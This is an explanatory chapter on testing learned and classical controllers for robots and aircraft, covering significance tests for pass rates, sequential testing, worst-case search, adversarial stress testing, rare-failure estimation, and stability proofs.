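Suppose a new policy passes eight of ten runs and an old one passes six. If both had a true pass rate of 70%, their scores would still differ by two or more passes 46% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two pass rates, gives a p-value of 0.63, the probability of a result at least this uneven if the policies were equally good. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

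If we assume beforehand that every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a Bayesian calculation gives the new policy an 82% chance of being the better of the two. An engineer who has to install one of them today should pick the new policy, but the result is far too weak to publish as an improvement.

At the same rates over 100 runs per policy (80 passes against 60), the p-value falls below 0.01. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference needs about 82 runs per policy. Smaller differences require many more runs, and *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 per policy for 60% against 70%.

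The tester can save runs by starting both policies from the same states. McNemar's test then uses only the starts on which the outcomes differ. If the policies are equally good, each of these starts is equally likely to favour either one. In the example, the most favourable pairing is that the new policy passes on two starts where the old one fails and the reverse never happens. The p-value is then 0.5, which is far from significant. With ten starts, a significant result needs at least six on which the outcomes differ, even if they all favour the same policy.

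Pairing saves more runs when the two policies' outcomes agree more often. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 pairs of runs if the policies disagree on 30% of starts. If the outcomes of two policies with pass rates of 60% and 80% are unrelated, the policies disagree on 44% of starts, and pairing saves nothing. Pairing helps most when some starts are hard for every policy, and least when the policies choose their commands partly at random.

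Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a test. The intervals for 80 and 66 passes out of 100 overlap, running from 71% to 87% and from 56% to 75%, but the difference is significant at the 5% level. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that two policies are equally good either. With ten runs each, it would miss all but large differences.

On hardware, the comparison also has to rule out causes of a difference in results other than the policies. At the Toyota Research Institute, the evaluators did not know which policy they were running. They used a camera overlay to reset the scene to the same starting image for each policy, and ran the policies in random order so that a change in lighting would not always affect the same one. The team used 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition.

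### Runs that belong together

The formulas assume that runs are independent, but many are not. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, lets a robot do one job after another without resetting the scene, so a part dropped in the first job can spoil the fifth. The benchmark therefore counts the whole sequence as one observation. Runs can also be dependent because they share an operator, a calibration or a warm motor.

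Claims about new objects or plants raise the same problem. Suppose a robot hand tries 20 unfamiliar objects five times each. If the object largely decides the outcome, the 100 trials give about as much information as 20, and the measured success rate is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way instead of 10. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* therefore calls for testing 93 objects before claiming a success rate on unseen objects to within 10 points.

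If a claim covers only the tasks tested, the differences between those tasks are not a matter of chance, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty within each task before combining the results. *SHAPE* (2026) does this for a robot hand tested on six tasks, with 20 trials per task. Some of its comparisons use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two policies within each task and then pools the evidence. A claim about tasks in general would need a sample of tasks, and six would be a small sample.

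### Many comparisons

Comparing four policies with each other takes six tests. If all four are equally good and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to fall below 0.0083. The Holm correction applies that limit to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for the later ones, so it finds more real differences with the same protection against false alarms.

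Acceptance tests also need the correction for multiple comparisons. If a controller completes 40 rollouts without a failure on each of five plants, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on a given plant is at most 7.2%. To be 95% confident in all five limits at once, the tester has to raise each limit to 10.9%.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* suggests 40 runs per kind of parameter variation to rank the variations roughly by how much they hurt a policy. Before naming a variation as harmful, the tester should have 101 runs with it and 101 without it.

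Pooling results across tasks can reveal a difference that single tasks can't. The Toyota Research Institute compared policies trained on one task with large behaviour models, which were trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on that one. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned models were significantly better on only three of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of their earlier training, and the single-task policy did better on one. When the team pooled the results over the tasks, the fine-tuned models were clearly better. Under changed conditions, the fine-tuned models were significantly better on ten of the 16 tasks.

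A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the comparisons that the tester counts. Researchers who try several measures and report only the most flattering one have made several comparisons but appear to have made one. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) avoided this by fixing their protocol and one main prediction before the test data existed. They predicted that a learned controller starting from generic PID gains would achieve a control cost at least 5% lower than that of a heavily tuned PID controller on held-out plants. The controller missed this target on all three families of plants. Controllers that started from the tuned PID improved on it by 1.9 to 3.5%, but the paper reports this as a secondary result.

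### Stopping early

Testers naturally look at results as they arrive. If they repeat an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first significant result, they are more likely to get a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed this in simulation for Barnard's test, which is commonly used to compare two pass rates. Adding runs after an inconclusive result and testing again also makes a false alarm more likely.

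Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly as runs accumulate. In STEP, a method from the same paper, the tester sets the false-alarm rate and the maximum number of runs in advance. A rule computed beforehand then determines, for every pair of success counts, whether to stop or continue. For two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, STEP and two older sequential tests would have stopped after 17 to 23 runs per checkpoint. For two policies that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs each, none of the tests reached a decision. If those were the true success rates, reaching one would take about 500 runs per policy.

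Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the program updates it:

X becomes X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

All scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier runs only. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average. The chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop when X reaches 20 and call the new policy better with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If ξ stays at 0.5, each start that only the new policy passes multiplies X by 1.5. The two such starts in the ten-run example bring X to 2.25, and it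 would take eight in a row to pass 20.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalysed comparisons from the Toyota Research Institute on ten long tasks, five of them simulated. The table shows the total rollouts needed.

| Method | Simulated | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older method, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

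Most of the further reduction in runs came from partial credit, since the older WSR method did about as well as N-SCORE here. N-SCORE did better in harder cases, such as comparing returns that vary a lot. With partial credit, a policy that usually completes five of six steps can outscore one that finishes the whole job more often, so this scoring is appropriate only if unfinished work has some value. WSR and N-SCORE both need independent runs.

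### What averages hide

Two policies with the same average return can carry very different risks. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes two hypothetical robots. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and the other cooks a decent breakfast every day.

In this invented example, policy E scores 100 in 85% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. Policy F always scores 85. Policy G scores 90 in 96% of rollouts and −35 in the other 4%, perhaps because it damages the machine.

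| Measure | Policy E | Policy F | Policy G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 85 | 90 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 0 | 85 | 40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 49 | 85 | 61 |
| Mean minus median absolute deviation | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The 10th percentile is the score that a tenth of rollouts fall below. Policy G ranks first on this measure because fewer than a tenth of its rollouts fail. Conditional value at risk is the average score of the worst 10% of rollouts, so it includes those failures.

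The last two rows are lower confidence bounds, a term from optimisation for the mean minus a multiple of the spread. The user chooses a larger multiple when steadiness matters more; here it is 1. Flageat and colleagues measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, because a few odd rollouts barely affect it. That is a drawback in a safety test. More than half of each policy's rollouts have exactly the same score, so this spread is zero for all three policies, and the bound includes no penalty even for the burned eggs that motivated its use. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

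Estimating worst-case performance takes more data than estimating the mean. With 20 rollouts, the worst 10% is only two rollouts. The tester should therefore choose a percentage that includes enough rollouts for a reliable estimate, and also report the worst rollout.

### Combining scores over tasks and training runs

Most current advice on comparing training methods goes back to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, while most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They drew small random sets from the 100 runs and computed the median score over the games, as those papers had. The medians varied so much that the published order of two of the algorithms may have been wrong, and a reliable median would have required 50 to 100 runs. Most of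 the algorithms' uncertainty intervals also overlapped heavily on six simulated control tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using a stratified bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the combined score. This method redraws the training runs at random within each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. On the Atari games, this worked with about ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

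"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean for the combined score, which drops the best and worst quarter of all runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median, and a single extreme score can't dominate it. But it is a bad basis for accepting a controller. A method that scores 1 on six of eight tasks and 0 on the other two has a perfect interquartile mean, because the worst quarter contains all the failures. The paper's optimality gap is closer to a pass condition. It is the average shortfall below a target score, with no credit for exceeding the target, and in this example it would be 0.25 for a target of 1. The paper also suggests plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which shows the failures directly.

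Later work has added the single-policy measures of Flageat and colleagues, the sequential tests, and the method of Patterson and colleagues for choosing one setting across all tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood also measure how much training runs differ on a single task, by dividing the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores by the range of possible scores. A confidence interval for the average doesn't measure this, because it narrows as runs are added, while the risk of drawing a bad policy stays the same. On the pendulum task, even a band of one standard deviation around the mean missed the 30% of runs that failed. With 100 training runs, five lie below the 5th percentile, but with ten, the estimate of that percentile depends almost entirely on the worst run.

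## Searching for the worst case

Random tests show how a controller usually behaves, but they are a slow way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median policy fell once in 110,000 runs, so a tester would need over 300,000 runs, more than were used in training, to be fairly sure of seeing a fall.

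Random testing also makes no use of near misses. A cart that settles with 4 cm to spare and one that settles with 1 mm to spare both pass, although the second suggests that a failure is close. A search uses this difference. The tester sets ranges for the plant's parameters, the starting state and the disturbances, and defines a safety margin that is negative when the run fails. An optimisation program then runs the loop, calculates the margin and chooses the next run to reduce it.

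Engineers call this search falsification. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as showing that at least one starting state leads the controller to violate its specification. One such state is enough, so the search doesn't have to cover them all.

### Turning a pass condition into a number

Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions on signals that change over time. It comes with rules that give every condition a margin. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, use these rules among others:

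| Condition | Margin |
|---|---|
| x is at most c | c − x |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, during an interval | the smallest margin of A in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | the largest margin of A in the interval |

If "settles" means staying within 5 cm of the target for one second, "the cart settles within two seconds" becomes:

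F[0,2] G[0,1] ( |x| ≤ 5 cm )

F means "eventually" and G means "always", so the cart must stay within 5 cm of the target for a full second, starting at some moment in the first two seconds. The table shows a worked example using an invented run.

| Time t, in seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target, in cm | 100 | 40 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
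| 5 cm minus the distance | −95 | −35 | −7 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Smallest value from t to t + 1 s | −95 | −35 | −7 | −2 | 1 | – | – |

The largest number in the last row is 1, so the run passes with a margin of 1 cm. If the distance at 2.5 s had been 6 cm, the entry at 2.0 s would have been −1 and the run would have failed by 1 cm. A real test has to use every simulation step, because the cart could leave the band between two of these samples.

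The cart from the first section, with K = 2 and a delay of 0.1 s, has a margin of 4.4 cm on this condition. With the motor at 65% strength the margin is about zero, and at half strength it is −5.8 cm. Because the margin shrinks steadily as the motor weakens, a search can follow the decrease toward a failure long before reaching one.

Conditions in different units need scaling before the tester combines them. One of Yancosek and Baheri's test plants is a car that must stay below 80 mph with its engine below 1,400 rpm. If the car is 2 mph under the first limit and 20 rpm under the second, the smaller margin is 2, so the search would try to push the road speed over its limit even though the engine is proportionally closer to its own. Dividing each margin by its limit solves this.

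### How engineers clear an aircraft's control laws

Before a new aircraft's flight tests, engineers have to show the authorities that its control laws work safely, a process called clearance. In *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004) write that the key question is where in the flight envelope the aircraft is safe to fly. The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). At every point in it, engineers look for the combination of values for the uncertain parameters that gives the worst result.

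Engineers traditionally search for the worst case on a grid. At each of many flight conditions, they run corner tests, which cover every combination of the uncertain parameters' minimum and maximum values, as Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen describe in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*. Each additional parameter doubles the number of tests. In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga counted the cases for a simulated fighter at eight combinations of speed and altitude and 51 angles of attack. There were 13,056 cases with five uncertain parameters and 26,112 with six. The six-parameter grid took his computer about seven hours, and he estimated that the full set of parameters would take about 500 times as long, which is nearly five months.

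From 1999 to 2002, research institutes, manufacturers and universities tried out five alternatives under GARTEUR, the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe. One was to search for the worst case by optimisation. Forssell and Hydén continued this work in *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, using ADMIRE, another simulated fighter. Its control system is supposed to limit the angle of attack, and they looked for the conditions, including speed and altitude, in which an abrupt combination of stick movements drove that angle highest.

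| Method | Parameters | Runs | Highest angle of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 | 2,160 | 30.1° |
| Genetic algorithm | 7 | 737 | 33.3° |
| Simulated annealing | 7 | 392 | 33.2° |
| Simulated annealing | 16 | 716 | 38.0° |

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of test cases and repeatedly combines and alters those on which the controller performs worst. Simulated annealing moves at random from case to case, and over time accepts fewer moves to cases the controller handles better. Both found a worse case than the grid search did, in far fewer runs.

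The grid search found the right corner for the five uncertain parameters, but it missed the worst flight condition, near Mach 0.45 and 2,200 m, because it had points only at Mach 0.4 and 0.5 and at 2,000 and 3,000 m. The further rise to 38.0° came with nine more parameters, including errors in the airspeed and angle-of-attack sensors. Forssell and Hydén didn't attempt a grid for those.

Using a model of the Harrier jump jet, Bates and colleagues found that at three of seven flight conditions, the combination of parameter values with the smallest stability margin was not at the extremes, so testing only the extremes would have missed it. At 110 knots, the shift in the centre of gravity in the worst combination was only about 14% of the largest shift allowed.

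Lowenberg and Jones, in *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, studied the same model. They first found the angles of attack at which the nominal aircraft came closest to failing, and varied the uncertain parameters only there. The grid had cleared all seven flight conditions, but their method found violations in three of them and took about 40% as long. Part of this success comes from how far each method could vary the parameters. When several aerodynamic parameters vary together, the industry shrinks each variation, because they are unlikely to all be extreme at once. The grid always varied all three aerodynamic parameters, while Lowenberg and Jones could pick one or two and vary them further.

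Search had a more modest advantage in Varga's comparison. With five parameters, the grid was faster than any of his search programs, and on the small parameter sets the grid and the search cleared almost the same flight conditions. Search helped with the full sets, which it finished in 12 to 15 hours, and it found many more angles of attack at which the aircraft failed the stability requirement.

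Varga's search needed a margin without sudden changes in slope, but the industry's requirement is a region with corners on a plot of gain against phase. He replaced the region with an ellipse during the search, then checked the worst cases against the original region. A tester can do the same with any awkward pass condition, provided they use the original condition to decide whether the controller passes.

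Ten flight control specialists from industry assessed the five techniques. Selier and colleagues report that the specialists found optimisation the most promising, because it works with any criterion that an engineer can express mathematically. They also noted that it can't guarantee finding the worst case.

### The German Aerospace Center's workflow

Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (2025) combines search with two other kinds of test to check the controller of HAP-ALPHA, an uncrewed solar aircraft from the German Aerospace Center with a wingspan of 27 m and a planned weight of 136 kg. The controller is a classical design, but all three kinds of test only require running the closed loop in simulation, so they would also work for a neural network.

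The first step is a set of automated requirement tests, covering commands, gusts, turbulence and faults such as a jammed rudder. A program runs them at several altitudes and speeds and compares the results with the written requirements. This takes about two hours, so the engineers can repeat it after every significant change. About 4% of the tests failed. Some of these failures were false alarms, where the software that protects the aircraft from stalling or overspeeding activated as planned but the test counted this as poor tracking.

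The second step searches over eleven parameters for the worst response to a gust. Six are aerodynamic values that can be off by up to 15%, and the others are the centre of gravity, altitude, airspeed, and the gust's length and direction. The search found cases that broke three of the six limits. The load reached 2.39 g, above the limit of 2 g, and in other cases the aircraft flew 8% above its maximum permitted speed or slightly below its stall speed.

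In the third step, Weiser held the aerodynamic values and centre of gravity fixed at four settings, the three worst cases and the nominal values, and ran 3,000 simulations at each with random flight conditions and gusts. None of the 12,000 runs was worse than what the search had found. This is good evidence that the search had not missed a worse gust, but weaker evidence about the aerodynamics, because the runs used only four sets of values.

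In the random runs, the distribution of loads was the same for all four sets, so the gusts caused the failures and retuning the controller would probably not help. Weiser recommends flying only in calmer conditions. The aircraft exceeded its speed limits only with the worst-case aerodynamic values. Every run included a severe gust, so the results give the risk per severe gust, not per flight hour.

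Weiser confirmed that the tests had executed every branch of the control software. This check would mean little for a learned controller, because a typical network carries out the same sequence of calculations at every step, and a single run could reach full coverage. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes newer searches that instead try to explore the network's possible patterns of internal activity.

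### Bayesian and evolutionary search

When simulations are slow, the tester wants to learn as much as possible from each run. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far. For any untested case, the model estimates the margin and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program next runs a case where the margin is probably small, or where it could be small because no nearby tests have ruled that out.

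An evolutionary method called CMA-ES needs no such model. It draws a group of cases from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the smallest margins, and moves and reshapes the distribution to fit them.

Yancosek and Baheri's BEACON combines the two. It uses Bayesian optimisation to choose 20 cases to run within a box of parameter values. It then centres the next box on the five worst cases and sets its width according to how far apart they are. After two boxes without progress, it jumps to an unexplored region.

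One of the five systems used to test BEACON is a neural network that holds a magnet at a commanded height above an electromagnet. The search chose eight successive target heights. The network failed if the magnet rose too high or took more than two seconds to settle at a new height. With a limit of 200 runs, BEACON made the network fail in 87.5% of runs. Bayesian optimisation alone reached 79.7% at best, and CMA-ES reached 91.9% but used 1,157 runs on average.

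These percentages measure how well the search concentrates on failures. The network will fail far less often in ordinary use. The percentages may also count one weakness hundreds of times, since neighbouring cases tend to fail for the same reason. Yancosek and Baheri don't report how often random cases failed. Failures were evidently common here, so the experiment is weak evidence that BEACON would find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

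### Finding the most likely failure

A disturbance such as wind can take a new value at every step, which gives the search hundreds of numbers to choose. It will often find a failure that needs an absurd run of bad luck. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents as a general framework, looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

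maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

A reinforcement learning program chooses a sequence of disturbances, one at each step of the simulation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator returns the probability of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and that the program's reward depends on both. The program doesn't need access to the controller's internals.

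Suppose wind gusts follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. A drone might crash after a single gust of four standard deviations, or after three gusts in a row of two standard deviations each. The second sequence is about seven times as likely, so an engineer should probably deal with it first.

Lee applied the method to a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. That would suit a developer who has retrained a policy and wants to know whether the new version has weaknesses the old one didn't.

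If the program is rewarded for choosing likely disturbances, it may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The usual remedy is an extra reward for getting closer to a failure, such as for reducing the distance between a car and a pedestrian. For cases where no such reward was available, Koren and Kochenderfer used an algorithm built for problems with very rare rewards. It found failures in driving scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods could not.

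### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid fell, not how close it came to falling, so they had no margin to guide their search. The finished policy also rarely fell, so they couldn't learn from its falls. But earlier versions of the policy had fallen often during training, and the training program had recorded the starting pose each time.

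They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training. To test the finished policy, the program draws many random starting poses, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. The table shows the median number of runs before the first failure, over five policies per task.

| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen by prediction |
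|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated car, driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |

Finding a case where the humanoid fell took six minutes instead of 77 hours. Even with the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the method was about 60 times faster. The predictor has to rank the starting poses well, but its probabilities don't need to be accurate.

The method relies on the finished policy failing in similar ways to earlier versions. A simpler method, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures in training, can miss failures when this doesn't hold. It was usually faster than random testing on the humanoid, but one policy had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others.

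The predictions also helped choose a policy. Of 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Learned disturbances

A tester can also train an adversary, as some robust training methods do, to watch the robot and disturb it at the worst moments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They began in simulation with a simple walking policy and pushes of up to 100 N in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests, which used constant, changing, maximum-strength or very brief random pushes, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the trained adversary made the robot fall every time.

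The adversary's success in making the robot fall depended on how it was rewarded. When Shi and colleagues gave it the negative of the walking policy's reward, the robot tracked its commanded speed badly but stayed upright. In the version that worked, the adversary lost reward for every moment the robot had not failed, and gained some for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. A further penalty kept the disturbances smooth, because without it the adversary flipped between the two extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

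They then tested a much stronger policy, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the commanded speed, add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and apply forces of up to 15 N to its feet. No single one of these made the robot fall, but any two together did. The attack that combined commands and tilt errors also toppled the real robot. When the tilt error was capped at 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

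Shi and colleagues measured tilt errors that peaked at almost 3° while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. But an adversary that sees the robot's state can time each error to do the most harm, and ordinary sensor errors aren't timed this way. The result shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it would cause a fall.

People had much more trouble than the adversary finding such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simple policy with joysticks, and three succeeded. But the adversary had trained for a long time, and the volunteers would presumably have done better with more practice.

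The effect was smaller in a study of aircraft control. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, let an adversary vary the aerodynamics of a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft within limits taken from flight data. Over 1,000 trials, a learned policy's average path error rose from 2.29 m under random variations to 2.77 m under the adversary, while a classical controller's rose from 4.98 m to 5.96 m. The learned policy had trained against an adversary, which probably made it harder to disturb.

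To compare training methods, Marquis and colleagues tested policies against an adversary trained on a separate classical controller, so that no policy faced disturbances tailored to it. This makes the ranking fair, but it is a weak way to find any one policy's worst case. Policies trained against an adversary for 500 rounds had an average error of 4.21 m, compared with 4.94 m for policies trained on random variations. Adversarial training for only 100 rounds gave the worst results of all.

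### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Search finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Suppose a policy fails with probability p, and the tester estimates p from n random runs. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to:

1 / √(np)

To estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs enough runs to see about 100 failures. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is a million runs. The estimate will then be within 10% of the true value only about two thirds of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 3.8 million runs.

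Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often and correcting for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in service, and let c(x) be 1 if the policy fails in that case and 0 otherwise. Then:

p = sum over x of P(x) c(x)

The tester draws cases from a different distribution Q(x) that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) doesn't change the sum:

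p = sum over x of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × c(x)

This is the average of the weighted result [P(x) / Q(x)] × c(x) when the cases come from Q. The estimate is therefore:

p̂ = (1/n) × sum over runs of [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ)

If a case is ten times as common in testing as in service, each failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure. The resulting estimate of the failure rate in service is correct on average for any test distribution Q that gives some probability to every case that can fail.

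Suppose 1% of starting states are awkward, the policy fails from 1% of those, and it never fails from the rest, so p is again 1 in 10,000. If the tester draws half of the starts from the awkward group, each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% then takes about 20,000 runs instead of a million. Drawing only awkward starts would halve the number again, but if the policy also failed from some ordinary starts, the tester would miss those failures and the estimate would be too low.

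Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose Q. If f(x) is the probability of failure from start x, the estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. For the car, it took 750 instead of 11,000. They could check the humanoid estimates against the failure rate they had measured with 20 million random runs.

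If the predictor rates a risky start as safe, the tester rarely draws it, and with limited runs the estimated failure rate is usually too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests and, if those produce several failures, using the estimate from the random tests instead. This at most doubles the work.

### Implausible failures and searches that find nothing

An unrestricted search will eventually find a failure that nobody needs to fix, such as a 50 kg robot falling over when pushed with 10,000 N. Ranges based on measurements help here too, but the search should also limit how fast a disturbance can change. Shi and colleagues let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s.

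A search also needs limits on which combinations of changes it may try. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, identified six causes of falls in hardware experiments, such as sensor drift and slipping feet. It then simulated 81,920 runs that combined one to three causes as often as these had occurred together in reality. The runs were meant to provide training data, but a tester could use the same frequencies to choose which combinations to allow.

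If a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have stopped too early, become stuck near a harmless minimum or used ranges that were too narrow. In a demonstration, Shi and colleagues retrained a robot's walking policy until it withstood an adversary that could push the robot to one side only. A new adversary that could push both ways made it fall again, mostly by pushing it to the other side. Testers should therefore always run a new search, with a new adversary, after retraining.

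The simulator may also be unable to produce the failure, in which case a search inside it can't be trusted, however long it runs. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined networks that predict a robot's motion in place of a physics simulator and were trained on recordings that contained no falls. At most 0.2% of 512 runs in these learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 runs in a physics simulator.

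A tester can check that the search is able to find failures by running it on a deliberately weakened controller or by widening the ranges until the controller fails. Widening the ranges also gives a more useful result than "no failure found". Shi and colleagues did the reverse, reducing the strength of the pushes until the robot withstood its adversary. They then compared policies by the smallest push that still caused a fall.

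A report on a search should give the method, the ranges, the number of runs and restarts, and the smallest margin found, even if it is positive. The number of runs has to include those used to train an adversary or a predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did when they added the 70 minutes. The report should also give the result of random testing with the same budget. If random testing came just as close to a failure, the search added nothing. If neither found a failure, only a proof can rule one out over the whole range.

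## Proving behaviour over a whole range of parameters

A proof covers every plant in a stated set, including those never tested, which no number of random runs can do. For linear loops, a proof can take just a few lines of arithmetic. For loops with neural networks, proofs exist only for fairly small systems, and most cover a range of starting states on a single plant.

### Kharitonov's theorem

The behaviour of a linear loop without delay depends on the roots of a polynomial, such as:

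s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀

The coefficients of the loop's characteristic polynomial combine properties of the plant and controller, such as mass, friction and gain. If every root of the polynomial has a negative real part, the loop is stable, meaning that all movements die out. When the engineer knows only a range for each coefficient, there are infinitely many polynomials to check. In 1978 the mathematician Vladimir Kharitonov proved that checking four is enough, however many coefficients there are.

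Each of the four polynomials sets every coefficient to the lowest or highest value in its range, in a fixed pattern. Suppose a₀ lies between 2 and 10, a₁ between 4 and 6, and a₂ between 3 and 5. A cubic of this form with positive coefficients is stable exactly when a₂ × a₁ is greater than a₀.

| a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₂ × a₁ | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, 2 | low, 4 | high, 5 | 20 | yes |
| high, 10 | high, 6 | low, 3 | 18 | yes |
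| low, 2 | high, 6 | high, 5 | 30 | yes |
| high, 10 | low, 4 | low, 3 | 12 | yes |

All four polynomials are stable, so the loop is stable for every combination of coefficients in the box. If a₀ could reach 13, the polynomial in the last row would not be stable. With eleven uncertain coefficients, the box has 2,048 corners, but the theorem still requires checking only four.

The theorem assumes that the coefficients vary independently. In a real plant, one mass may affect several coefficients, so the box also contains polynomials that no plant can produce. A pass is still a valid proof, but a failure may come from a plant that can't exist.

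Nothing this simple works for a ReLU network, because each of its linear regions has its own polynomial. Even if every polynomial is stable, switching between regions can make the loop unstable. Even checking a finished candidate for a proof can be hard. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, show that this check is co-NP-complete for one common kind of candidate, a Lyapunov function built from ReLU units. Unless P equals NP, no method can check every such candidate in a time that grows only as a power of its size.

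### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state of the plant a number, much like an energy. It has to be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every motion. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the plant settles at the target. To certify part of it, the engineer looks for a level c such that V falls at every state where V is below c, except the target. A motion that starts in this set of states can't leave it, because V would have to rise.

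Suppose the cart stands on a rounded hilltop that pulls it away from the target, and a network with a single neuron controls it:

rate of change of x = a × x + u

u = −2 tanh(x)

The command never exceeds 2 m/s. The nominal value of a is 0.8 per second, but on the real hill it could be anything from 0.5 to 1. With V = x²:

rate of change of V = 2x × (a × x − 2 tanh(x))

This is negative wherever the correction, 2 tanh(x), is larger than the pull, a × x. The pull grows with a, so it is enough to check the steepest hill, a = 1, where the correction is larger up to 1.91 m. The cart therefore settles from any start within 1.91 m, on every hill in the range. Because the same V works for every a, the proof holds even if a changes during the run. On the nominal hill the region of attraction extends to 2.46 m, so an engineer who analysed only that hill would overestimate the region guaranteed for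 the whole range.

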